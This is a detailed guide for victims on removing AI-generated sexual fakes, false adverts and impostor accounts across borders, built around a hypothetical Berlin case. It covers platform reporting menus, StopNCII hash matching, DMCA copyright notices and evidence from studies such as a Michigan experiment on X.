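# Getting AI-generated impersonations removed across borders

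## Working out who is where and what to ask for

An AI fake, usually called a deepfake, is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person (the depicted person) seems to do or say something they did not. The tools are widely available and mostly free, and one public photograph can be enough material. A February 2026 explainer from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, cites a 2023 count in which pornography made up 98 per cent of deepfake videos online and 99 per cent depicted women. That count is three years old and covers only video, so it gives little idea of how common false adverts and cloned voices are now.

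Nobody runs the whole internet, so a person who wants a fake removed has to ask the companies that carry it, or a regulator or court with power over those companies. Lawyers call that power jurisdiction, and they use the same word for the territory where it applies. Much of the law in this field works by notice and takedown, which means a service must act on content once someone reports it in the required form, though the details vary by country. UN Women's *Digital violence is intensifying* (2025) counted 117 countries that reported efforts against digital violence, and judged those efforts too fragmented for a problem that crosses borders.

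### A hypothetical case

In this invented case, a woman in Berlin finds 40 copies of a sexual fake that shows her face on another body. Twenty-five are on large platforms run from the United States, twelve are on pornographic sites with servers outside Germany, and three are on a Chinese video app. An advert also uses a clone of her voice to recommend a product she has never tried. She does not know who made any of this, but it appears to be somebody abroad.

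Before she sends anything, she needs to know who is involved, which country's law each party has to obey, and what to ask each one for.

### The parties and the law each one answers to

The woman herself can invoke German and EU law. Where she lives also affects which reporting forms she may use. In June 2026 Meta's special form for reporting intimate deepfakes accepted only residents of Texas and Florida, according to InternetUA's *Правила не працюють. Meta закликали посилити захист звичайних користувачів від сексуалізованих дипфейків* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended opening the form to all users.

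The maker is whoever ordered the fake from an AI tool. The company that runs the tool may be in another country, even when the maker and the victim go to the same school. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) describes an American example. In October 2023 a New Jersey teenager discovered that a classmate had fed her clothed Instagram photos into a website called Clothoff and shared the resulting nudes on Snapchat. She knew who had done it, which most victims never learn. Prosecutors still brought no charges, because they could not use what the school had gathered and because the classmate and the witnesses refused to cooperate. She sued the classmate in February 2024 and the website's operator in October 2025. Her complaint describes the operator as a British Virgin Islands company run by people in Belarus, with false addresses in Argentina.

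The uploader is the person who posts a given copy, who may not be its maker. People repost popular fakes very quickly. Louk gives the example of sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift, which drew more than 45 million views in 17 hours before they came down. By then thousands of strangers may have reposted a picture, each subject to the law where they live. Tracing the first uploader becomes nearly impossible, particularly if that person used a throwaway account and a VPN (a service that disguises where a connection comes from).

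A platform is a service that shows users' posts to the public. It must obey the law of its home country and, in practice, the law of any country that can fine or block it. These laws can differ. In the US, a provision known as section 230 has long shielded platforms from most claims over what their users post, and since a 1997 appeal ruling courts have applied it even where the company knew that the material was illegal. EU law requires the same company to deal with notices about illegal content. So the woman in Berlin may have a right against a Californian platform that a Californian court would not recognise.

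A hosting provider is a company that stores a website's content on its servers. Online platforms are also hosting providers, since they store what users upload. A site's operator may have given the domain registry a false name, and the server may be in Croatia, Estonia or China, but the companies that keep the site running are sometimes easier to find than its owner. Louk cites an analysis of 85 "nudify" websites, which turn photos of clothed people into nudes, and 62 of them relied on Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare, both American companies. Pornographic sites that display finished fakes, rather than selling a tool to make them, may use other suppliers, but it is worth checking which ones they use.

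Last comes the search engine. It stores none of the 40 copies, yet it is how an employer or a neighbour would find them.

Even when the law is on a victim's side, it may be hard to use against a particular party. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual fakes of members of the European Parliament, concludes that a sexual fake of an identifiable politician is clearly unlawful processing of personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the operators are anonymous or offshore. The GDPR requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but authorities can rarely enforce that requirement.

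### Four kinds of fake, and why the kind matters

Sexual fakes have the strongest removal rules. Many laws on non-consensual intimate images (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images shared without consent, now cover AI fakes. All fifty US states have an NCII law, and by Louk's count at least 45 have extended it to AI fakes or added a separate ban. The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. Britain has also set a 48-hour limit. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU has no fixed deadline, either in the GDPR or in the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms.

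A false advert uses somebody's face or voice to sell a product or a swindle. If nobody in it is undressed, the 48-hour rule does not apply, and the relevant laws are those on misleading consumers, unfair competition and false endorsement. Not every legal system protects a voice as such, which matters if the advert uses a cloned one. Many US states recognise a "right of publicity", which lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness and, increasingly, voice, though its scope varies. Federal appeal courts have disagreed about whether section 230 blocks such claims against platforms, so the same advert could support a valid claim against a platform in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles.

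Impostor accounts, which pretend to be the depicted person, may carry AI fakes or only stolen holiday photos, so a law about manipulated images may not cover them. *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (Koever, 2026) reports that Germany's justice ministry published a draft law against digital violence in April 2026. The actress Collien Fernandes objected that it would not cover her own case, which involves partly disputed allegations that fake profiles in her name sent men pornographic material. The version that the cabinet adopted on 7 October would make it a crime to run an account in another person's name if the account could seriously damage that person's reputation. It would also criminalise making or sharing sexual fakes without consent, and give victims a civil claim to have platforms delete unlawful content. *Digitale Gewalt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that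 the government expects the bill to produce 3,810 extra proceedings a year, but it still described the bill as a draft on 11 November, so the woman in Berlin cannot yet rely on it.

One item can belong to several kinds, as when an impostor account posts a sexual fake. She may then use whichever rule is quickest. The fake video and the advert in her case do not overlap, so she needs a separate request for each, on separate legal grounds, even if one person made both.

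### What she can ask for

Victims usually say that they want the thing gone. In practice there are seven outcomes, and different people grant them.

| Outcome | What happens | Who can bring it about | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide removal | The service deletes a copy for viewers in every country | Platform, site operator or hosting provider | Copies on other services and on people's own devices |
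| Geo-blocking | The service hides a copy from viewers in the country whose law it breaks | Platform or site operator | The copy itself, still visible elsewhere |
| Delisting | A search engine drops a page from its results | Search engine | The page, for anyone who has the link |
| Blocking of re-uploads | A service compares new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the image (hash matching) and stops copies | Platforms that use the fingerprint | Services that do not take part, and some altered versions |
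| Identification | The victim or the police learn who made or posted the fake | Platform or internet provider, usually after an official demand | Everything online |
| Compensation | The person or company responsible pays | A court, or a settlement | Everything online, unless the court also orders removal |
| Punishment | A court convicts the maker or uploader | Police, prosecutors and a criminal court | Copies that other people hold |

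The difference between the first two rows is easy to miss from inside the blocking country. If a platform geo-blocks the video in Germany, the woman in Berlin can no longer see it and may think she has succeeded, while her cousin in Toronto can still watch it. Platforms tend to delete content worldwide when it breaks their own rules and to geo-block it when it breaks only one country's law, so the grounds she gives in her notice can determine whether the video is deleted everywhere or only blocked in Germany.

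Taking content down does not automatically remove it from search results either. At the end of September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament across 200 websites known for sexual fakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. For 26 members, Google's index still held results from sites that authorities had already seized, including CFAKE, which had lost its domain in June. These results are still harmful because they show the member's name beside that of a pornographic site. The team used a custom search tool, and an ordinary search may rank the results differently or bury them. For 37 members, the search returned pages on which the researchers could find no content, either because it had been removed or because it had never existed. An adviser should therefore open each result before counting it as a live copy.

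Hash matching could spare the woman from hunting for some new uploads, but it needs the fingerprint of a known image. Louk notes that it also struggles with slight variations, so a cropped or re-edited copy of the video may get past the check.

Identifying, suing or prosecuting the person responsible leaves the copies online while the case runs. American law offers large sums on paper. California allows up to $150,000 in statutory damages, and the New Jersey teenager claimed that amount for each image. But a judgment against her classmate would not oblige a stranger in another country to delete a saved file. Criminal law can be just as narrow. Italy made spreading deepfakes an offence in October 2025, but Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, notes that the authorities act only if the victim complains, and that the offence covers the person who spreads the fake but not the tool.

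Some of these aims also conflict. Deleting a post can erase the traces that lead to the uploader, so a victim who may later want to identify that person has to save evidence first.

A sensible list for the woman in Berlin might include worldwide removal of the 25 copies on US-run platforms, with re-upload blocking where the platform offers it. She should ask the 12 pornographic sites for removal and search engines for delisting at the same time, because the sites may never reply. The three copies on the Chinese app should be deleted both there and on any version of the app that serves other countries, and the advert has to stop running. Identification and compensation can wait, provided that she keeps the evidence. All this takes a lot of correspondence, because a notice normally concerns particular web addresses. Shultz and colleagues complain that the GDPR's right to erasure, where it works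 at all, works one address and one person at a time.

### How often victims get help

The best recent UN figures come from *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a survey done for UN Women. It covered 641 women in public life, mostly journalists, activists and writers, in 119 countries. Six per cent said they had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. The questions about redress covered all kinds of online violence. A quarter of the women had reported an incident to the police, and 15 per cent had taken legal action against an abuser, a company or an employer. Among those who went to the police, 10 per cent said charges followed, or roughly one in forty of all the women surveyed. Another 27 per cent met reluctance or refusal to investigate, and 24 per cent felt that officers blamed them.

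The researchers recruited through professional networks and warn that the results are not generalisable. Journalists and activists probably find a lawyer more easily than most people do, so the rate for victims in general may well be lower. The survey also counts only police reports and legal action, so a woman who got a platform to delete a video of her within an hour, without involving the police, would be counted as having sought no redress.

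Some cases never start because no law covers the abuse. UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026) cites a World Bank finding that fewer than 40 per cent of countries have laws protecting women from cyber harassment or cyberstalking, which leaves some 1.8 billion women and girls without legal protection. Where a law exists, cases can still stall. The UN Women explainer describes police forces with backlogs in digital forensics, and platforms that are slow or unwilling to hand over data, especially when the request comes from another country. Platforms also reject some removal requests automatically, and they leave victims to find every copy and report it again.

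Passing a law on deepfakes does not seem to be enough. In an audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU, Shultz found 138 women and nine men in sexual fakes or in pages associated with them, and exposure was no lower in countries with such a law. Shultz plausibly attributes this to weak enforcement, but the comparison is weak evidence on whether takedown notices work, because a website in one country can show politicians from all the others. Some of the pages Shultz counted also held no fake, only a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudify app.

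In the Berlin case, the 25 copies on US-run platforms are at least hosted by companies with known addresses. She should expect the longest delays with the 12 pornographic sites and the unknown maker.

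## Saving the evidence and reporting under the platform's own rules

Reporting a fake to a platform doesn't require a lawyer and can be the quickest way to get it deleted. But a successful report removes the post and may also remove the uploader's account. X, for instance, promises to permanently suspend any account it identifies as the original poster of a non-consensual intimate image, according to Harlan, Jo and Crockett in *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a Harvard white paper on reporting systems. In *How to collect evidence*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns victims that the evidence will disappear if the platform blocks the other person's account.

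### What to save first

The victim should keep one log, with an entry for every copy she finds. Most of this list comes from RMIT University's *Collecting evidence*, an Australian guide for victims:

- the full web address of the post and the name of the site
- the uploader's account name, and anything else the profile reveals
- the date and time of the post, and the date and time she recorded it
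- a screenshot of each post, preferably of the whole page with its caption and comments
- any threats or other messages from the uploader, and messages from people who told her about the fake

If she recognises the photo used to make the fake, she should save that too, with a note of where she published it or whom she sent it to. The note may narrow down who made the fake, and the photo may support a copyright notice. RMIT University recommends keeping the log in one password-protected folder and the backup in another.

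Advice differs on whether to keep the sexual image itself. RMIT University recommends taking a screenshot of it. *How to preserve digital evidence and report cybercrime*, from the British charity The Cyber Helpline, says victims need not save explicit images and should record the offender's messages and account details instead. That is easier on the victim, and in a blackmail case the threats may be the best evidence. But someone who finds an AI fake of herself on a website may have only the clip to save. The hash-matching service described below also needs a file to work from. An adult victim who can face it is probably better off keeping one copy of each version, at least until she has made the hashes.

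The Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to do if you have had intimate images shared online* suggests finding copies with reverse image search, which searches with a picture instead of words. Harlan and colleagues warn that repeated searches for a fake can register as interest and push it higher in search results and recommendations, and that an abusive partner with spyware on the victim's phone could see the searches. It makes sense to search thoroughly once and log everything in the same sitting.

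The British helpline also advises people who may want legal action to contact the police before they report the content, in case the platform removes evidence too early. However, the fake stays up in the meantime, and the police may not help. Of 320 clients who told the helpline in 2025 that they had already gone to the police, 244 described a negative experience, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. A victim with a complete log can reasonably contact the police and the platform on the same day. Gwent Police, a Welsh force, will take a report even from someone who could not save anything. Since February 2026, victims in England and Wales have also been able to report to the police online. The police chiefs' announcement, NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026), counts fake images as intimate image abuse.

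### If anyone in the image may be under 18

Different rules apply to images of minors. Gwent Police tell people to take a screenshot only if they are sure that everyone shown is 18 or over. If they are unsure, they should not copy the image or send it to anyone, even the police, because doing so could be a crime. RMIT University gives Australians the same warning about saving images of under-18s, including images of themselves.

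AI fakes make age harder to judge. In a face swap, the body may belong to a stranger of unknown age, and the maker may have used a school photo of a woman who is now thirty. When in doubt, it is safest to write down the web address and account name, copy nothing, and contact a specialised service.

One such service is Take It Down, which is separate from the US Act of the same name. NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children, runs it and gives companies digital fingerprints of sexual images of minors. NCMEC's *Participating Online Platforms* explains that the companies scan only their public or unencrypted services.

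In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs Report Remove with the children's helpline Childline. A young person can submit up to 50 images or videos in one report without revealing their identity. Analysts assess the material, send digital fingerprints of illegal images to internet companies, and request removal where the material is online. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,894 reports in 2025, up 66 per cent on the year before. Analysts took action on 1,175 of them. Faked imagery featured in 21 per cent of all reports.

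### Filing the report

A platform's own rules apply to all its users, so the victim does not have to prove that the image breaks any country's law. Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven services as a victim would and recorded the menus, questions and replies. They did not measure how often the companies removed images. They captured several of the menus on 18 May, the day before platforms' 48-hour removal duty under US law took effect, so some have probably changed.

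| Service | Reporting without an account | Best match in the ordinary reporting menu | During the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Separate form | "Adult content", then "My nude images have been shared" | Not stated |
| Instagram | Separate form | "Nudity or sexual activity", then the option on nude images | Not stated |
| TikTok | Separate form | "Sexual content", which mentions a separate form | Hidden from the reporter only |
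| X | Possible | "Private or Non-Consensual Content" | Hidden from the reporter only |
| Snapchat | Possible, but a missing username may limit the investigation | "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" | No action until the review |
| Reddit | Possible, but Reddit prefers logged-in reports | "Non-consensual intimate media" | Not stated |
| Google Search | Possible, but Google encourages signing in | "It shows a sexual image of me" | Not stated |

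Some reporting menus could mislead the victim of an AI fake. Snapchat's wording suggests that she took a nude photo and somebody leaked it. TikTok's category for misinformation and AI-generated content concerns misleading material that could endanger people or disrupt elections. Reddit also offers "Manipulated content" and "Impersonation". A sexual fake could fit all of these categories, but the one for intimate images is usually the better choice because it is the one that deals with consent.

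Not every company's policy clearly covers fakes either. Meta, Reddit and Snapchat mention AI-generated images. X refers to pictures that somebody took, or appears to have taken, without consent. Google had not updated its policy since 2023, and the policy did not mention AI. The victim should therefore say in any free-text box that the image is an AI fake, that she is the person it depicts and that she did not consent.

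The companies also have different requirements. Meta accepts a report from the person depicted as enough to show that an image is non-consensual, but the image must also be sexual and non-commercial. Google requires that the image shows her nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state, that she did not consent, and that nobody is currently paying her for it. Reddit does not accept screenshots as evidence from people without an account, so if she has no account, the web address matters more than a screenshot.

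Her reporting options can still depend on where she lives. The Facebook and Instagram menus offered a more detailed report for intimate images only in the US, and access to Meta's special deepfake form was even more restricted. A European who cannot access either has to use the ordinary menu.

None of the seven services gave a clear deadline or a way to ask follow-up questions. X promised to notify the victim after "a few days", and Meta promised to review the report as quickly as possible. TikTok and X also hide the reported post from her feed while everyone else can still see it. She may easily mistake this for removal, so she should check from a logged-out browser or ask a friend to look.

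Blocking the uploader can also prevent a victim from reporting them, so it is safer to report first and block afterwards. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults about reporting intimate images. One of them had repeatedly blocked her abuser on Reddit and then found that she could not file a report against him.

The interviewees generally described the process as hostile, opaque and ineffective, and many left the platforms as a result. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common such experiences are. The interviews also took place in 2025, before the 48-hour duty took effect. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who had reported intimate image abuse got no reply.

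Of the services in the Harvard study, only X and Reddit publish separate figures for intimate images. Reddit received 137,536 reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 per cent. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or mistaken reports, so Reddit did not necessarily ignore half of the victims. X received 76,392 reports in the second half of 2024.

Harlan and colleagues want platforms to hide an image as soon as the depicted person reports it, and to check the report afterwards. They argue that leaving a real intimate image up does far more harm than briefly hiding a lawful one. One objection is that people would file false reports to silence others. Meta's figures suggest that mistakes already happen often: in the last quarter of 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of its decisions on adult nudity and sexual content, and Meta restored 750,000 items. These figures are weak evidence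 about the proposal, though, because they cover all nudity decisions, most of which involved no complaint from a depicted person. A quick appeal, which the paper also recommends, would prevent much of the harm from false reports.

### Blocking new uploads with StopNCII

A report deals with one post. StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta, is meant to stop the same image from coming back. Adults anywhere in the world can use it for nude or sexual images of themselves. *How StopNCII.org Works* and the service's *FAQ* describe the process:

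1. The victim selects up to 20 images or videos on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each file. The hash is a short code from which nobody at StopNCII can see the picture, and the file itself never leaves the device.
3. She receives a case number and a PIN, which let her check or withdraw the case. SWGfL cannot recover either of them.
4. SWGfL adds the hashes to its bank and sends them to the member companies, including companies that join later.
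5. The companies compare the hashes with uploads. If one matches, they review the content and remove it if it breaks their own policy. It may take three to five days before she sees any update.

A match does not oblige a company to delete anything. Members include Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X, and Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reported that Google was joining. The service accepts deepfakes if they are nude or semi-nude and the victim has the file, according to its FAQ, so Engadget was wrong to report that it does not work for AI-generated images.

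StopNCII's main weakness is that it can miss altered copies, especially of videos. For pictures it uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, which give similar codes to pictures that look alike, so they tolerate small changes, though not always a crop or a filter. For videos it uses MD5, which gives a completely different code if a single byte of the file changes, so a clip that has been shortened or compressed again will no longer match. SWGfL therefore suggests also hashing a few screenshots from the video, which may catch the thumbnail.

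A newly generated fake is a different picture and needs a new hash, even if the maker used the same photo of the same woman. Harlan and colleagues warn that abusers can produce variants quickly once they notice that a victim is having copies removed. The victim has to find each variant and obtain the file. The service also does not cover encrypted messages or companies that have not joined, which probably include most sites that specialise in this material.

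By November 2025 the bank was protecting two million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That figure doesn't show how many uploads the companies have stopped. Membership is mostly voluntary, but Mortimer reports that Britain's new Crime and Policing Act will require companies to hash such images and share the hashes.

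### How much an experienced helpline gets removed

The Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, has the best figures on removal. It took 24,786 reports in 2025, but 20,396 were sessions with its website's chatbot and only 4,390 were calls or emails to staff. Staff reported 20,841 images from that year's cases to the companies carrying them, and another 4,165 from older cases. Mortimer puts the share removed so far at over 94 per cent.

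That leaves up to about 1,250 images from the 2025 cases, if the rate was the same for old and new ones. The helpline does not publish a list of the sites that kept them. Mortimer attributes the problem to platforms, "mostly based overseas", that refuse takedown requests. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image based sexual abuse a devastating letdown*, a British parliamentary committee found that about 10 per cent of such images stay online, often on foreign servers and on sites dedicated to abuse. The helpline gave the committee data, so the two findings may not be independent.

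Mortimer reports that images had appeared most often on general pornography sites (26.8 per cent), followed by private channels such as email and direct messages (19.6 per cent in total). Instagram's public pages accounted for 8.4 per cent and X for 6.2 per cent. These are the places where people found images, which may not be the places that refused to remove them.

The figures also contain very little information about AI fakes. The helpline received 63 reports of synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58 in 2024, and there is no separate removal rate for them. Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher, because victims often do not know a fake exists. SWGfL's *Responding to AI misuse and "Undressing" Images on Social Media* describes a growing number of people whose public photos others have "undressed" with AI.

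The 94 per cent figure is a poor forecast for someone reporting a fake on their own, because it mostly reflects reports of real photographs by staff who do this work every day. Still, it shows that most companies will remove an intimate image when an experienced organisation sends them the right link.

### The woman in Berlin

She cannot use that helpline because it serves only adults living in the UK, although Google lists it as its support service for Europe. The StopNCII website lists partner organisations in other countries, and SWGfL is piloting a clearing centre that lets charities abroad use the hash system for their clients.

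Her log will have 41 entries, for the 40 copies and the advert. She can then report the 25 copies on US-run platforms as intimate images, and check each result while logged out. She should also send one report to each of the 12 pornographic sites, since the Revenge Porn Helpline notes that reputable adult sites ban such material too. She should not wait long for an answer from them.

Next, she would use StopNCII. If the 40 copies turn out to be six different video files, she would hash all six, plus perhaps three stills from each. That makes 24 files, so she would need two cases, each with its own number and PIN. She can then delete the files if she does not need them as evidence. The advert does not qualify for StopNCII because nobody in it is nude.

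She should also log the date, reference number and outcome of every report. eSafety asks Australian victims for details of earlier reports to the platform, and she will need the same record if she later contests a refusal.

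## Sending a copyright notice

A victim who took the photo used to make a fake usually owns the copyright in that photo, and US law gives companies a financial reason to act on copyright complaints. The complaint procedure is in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which was added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Victims outside the US can use it too, but it helps only those who can truthfully claim a copyright, and it may give the uploader the victim's name and address.

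### Why companies act on these notices

The creator of a photo or film has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that infringers can owe between $750 and $30,000 per work even if the owner proves no loss, and up to $150,000 if they infringed wilfully. Courts can sometimes hold a company responsible for its users' infringement.

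Section 512 exempts a hosting provider from paying damages for its users' uploads if it registers an agent to receive complaints, has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, removes material "expeditiously" after a proper notice, and does not profit directly from infringement it could control. Search engines have a similar exemption, so a copyright notice can also get a page delisted. Section 230, which usually protects platforms from liability for what users post, does not cover copyright, so a platform that could safely ignore a privacy complaint risks having to pay damages if it ignores a copyright notice.

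According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, complying with a notice is always voluntary, and a company that refuses only loses its exemption. The law sets no deadline in hours, though the Office expects large services to act faster than small ones.

The incentive may also have weakened. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider was not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. A company is now liable for contributory infringement (helping someone else infringe) only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Two justices warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA's rules.

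The ruling's effect on companies that store the content themselves is less clear. Six days later a federal judge in California let a photographer continue his lawsuit against X, which he says ignored his notices about 111 photos. The judge reasoned that a platform that leaves content up after a specific notice may be infringing. Eric Goldman's blog post *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026) argues that an appeal court could reverse every part of that decision. It also notes that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, does not expect a material shift in enforcement. The large platforms will probably keep their notice systems for now, but a victim's threat to sue carries less weight than before *Cox*.

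### What the notice must contain

A valid notice is a written message to the company's registered agent, whose address is in a public directory on the Copyright Office's website. It must include:

- the signature of the copyright owner or of somebody authorised to act for the owner
- the work that the post infringes, such as the victim's original selfie
- the material to remove, with enough detail to find it, which normally means the exact web address
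- contact details for the sender
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits this use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is the owner or has the owner's authority

The sender does not need a lawyer or a registered copyright, and the Copyright Office publishes a sample notice. One notice can cover several posts on the same site, but it should list each post's web address, because the law doesn't require companies to search for other copies.

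Vague notices tend to fail. When University of Michigan researchers sent X a brief one, X asked for more information and left the image up. Details also matter if the case reaches court. The photographer who is suing X also sued TikTok over 22 photos, and in 2025 a judge found that complaint insufficient, partly because it did not state when he sent his notices or how he identified the posts. The victim's log should therefore include the full text of each notice.

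### If the uploader objects

After removing a post, the company must promptly tell the uploader, who can reply with a counter-notice. The counter-notice must give the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and state under penalty of perjury that he believes the company removed the post by mistake or misidentification. He must also accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. If he lives abroad, he must accept jurisdiction in any district where the company can be found.

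The company then sends the victim a copy of the uploader's objection. To keep its full protection, the company must restore the post 10 to 14 business days later, unless she first tells it that she has filed a court case to stop the uploader from infringing. If she doesn't, a sexual fake can return to the site even if the objection was false.

Many uploaders will not file a counter-notice, because it would reveal their identity to the victim. An uploader who gives a false name and address may be less worried.

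A claimant outside the US can send the notice for free and without accepting US jurisdiction. However, she makes a sworn statement under American law, and the uploader or the company could claim damages in the US if she knowingly lied. She may also have to find an American lawyer within two weeks to keep the fake down. Only owners of US works must register their copyright before they can sue, but if her selfie first appeared online, a court may have to decide which country she published it in.

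The Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper alternative to court, hears disputes worth up to $30,000. Its procedure is voluntary, so it is not much help against an uploader who refuses to take part.

### Who owns the picture

Appearing in a photo does not give a person its copyright. The Copyright Office's rule of thumb is that whoever pressed the button owns it. The victim of a fake almost never owns the fake itself, so her claim has to be that it copies or adapts an earlier picture whose copyright she owns.

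| What the uploader posted | Can she truthfully claim copyright? |
|---|---|
| Her own selfie, unaltered, for example on an impostor account | Yes |
| Her selfie after a "nudify" app has removed the clothes | Usually, because the face, pose and background are still hers |
| A new image or video that uses only her face from a selfie | Uncertain, and it depends on how much of the selfie is recognisable |
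| A fake made from a photo that somebody else took | No, unless the photographer authorises her or sends the notice himself |
| A fake with no identifiable source photo | No |
| A clone of her voice that speaks new words | No, unless the clip also reuses a recording that she made |

*A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the second Michigan study discussed below, calls the DMCA irrelevant to sexual deepfakes because the depicted person does not own them. That is too sweeping, because a woman who took the selfie used to make a deepfake can object to it as an unauthorised adaptation, whoever owns the deepfake. But the researchers are right that the law here is unsettled, and they list some of the open questions, such as how closely the fake has to resemble the original. If a model has learned her face from dozens of photos and generates a new picture, it may be hard to identify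 any one photo that it copied.

When someone else took the photo, she can ask the photographer for written permission to act on his behalf. A friend or a wedding photographer will probably agree. If the photographer is the former partner who made the fake, this option isn't available.

In a face swap, the body often comes from a commercial pornographic film, and the film's owner can send a notice in its own name. A victim who recognises the film could write to the producer, who may have staff to send such notices.

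Copyright is harder to use against imitated voices. It can protect a recording of somebody speaking, but not the sound of the voice, so an imitation that contains none of the recording does not infringe its copyright. Several proposed laws would give people rights in their own likeness and voice, and these are covered in the discussion of false adverts.

A victim shouldn't send a copyright notice without an honest claim, even if she expects the platform to accept it. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages and legal costs of the uploader or the platform. This doesn't cover an honest mistake about who owns a selfie, but it would cover a statement that she took a photo she knows an AI tool generated. The false statement would also give a hostile uploader a good answer in his counter-notice and something to use against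 her in public.

### The Michigan test on X

The best evidence that copyright notices can get fakes removed comes from an experiment in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The experiment tested whether X would treat the same kind of image differently depending on the ground for the complaint.

The team used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition and reverse-image services that the faces matched no real person. They then set up ten new X accounts with similar names, ages and activity. Each account posted all five pictures with the same three hashtags, for a total of 50 posts.

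The researchers reported the posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity. They filed a separate report for each post, using accounts that posed as the depicted women. In the copyright reports, they wrote that the woman owned the copyright in the photo, and in the nudity reports, that it was a photo of her. In both, they added that she did not consent and asked X to remove it immediately.

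| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time | All within 25 hours, 20.3 hours on average | None within 21 days |
| Effect on the five accounts that posted them | Temporary suspension and an email with the complaint | None |

X tended to remove all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes, so the 25 removals were probably not 25 separate decisions. Even so, a difference of 25 to none is far too large to be chance. In the team's earlier trials, reporting one copy did not remove an identical one, even on the same account.

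The two groups also differed in ways other than the legal ground. The copyright reports were longer, because X had rejected a short version. They were also sent about a week later, which is unlikely to matter since the researchers measured the time from each report. X's nudity form required an official ID, which an invented woman does not have. This might partly explain why X did not respond, although it never asked for anything.

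The results may not apply to every case. All five pictures showed white women who looked between their mid-20s and mid-30s, and the researchers note that victims of other races or genders might be treated differently. The posts averaged about eight views each, so the test cannot show how X would have handled a fake that was spreading quickly. The test also covered no platform other than X.

An AI model generated the pictures, so it is questionable whether anyone owned a copyright in them. X removed them anyway. The experiment therefore shows how X responded to a complete notice, but provides very little evidence about whether a victim of a real deepfake has a valid copyright claim.

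The university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, and the researchers took this as a sign of how little such boards can settle about a study's ethics. X did not know about the test, so it could not consent. The researchers chose X partly because it does not rely on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures, and they did not promote the posts. They admit that they used the DMCA outside its purpose, but argue that 25 notices are a negligible addition to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year, and that the benefit of exposing the problem outweighs the harm.

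### What has changed since 2024

The test took place before the US 48-hour rule existed. Since May 2026, X has had a separate reporting option under that rule, and it promises on its help page to remove validly reported content within 48 hours. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms that month and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple. It did not test whether reports led to removal.

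Nobody seems to have repeated the Michigan experiment. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studies sexualised images that people made with X's chatbot Grok, using data collected in February and March 2026. It did not track what happened to reports, and it relies on the 2024 result for removals. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, a University of Michigan article, quotes the lead researcher as saying that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." If that is right, the 48-hour rule should have narrowed the gap, but nobody has measured this yet.

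Copyright notices do not work as well everywhere. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of pirated video on Telegram, looked at channels where Telegram had not confirmed any removal. In these channels, Telegram had taken down a median of 31.4 per cent of the reported posts for publishers that valued reports with supporting context, against 12.7 per cent for publishers that wanted only links. The researchers caution that other factors may explain the difference. Even the higher figure is far below the share of posts X removed for the Michigan team.

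### Slower results on smaller sites

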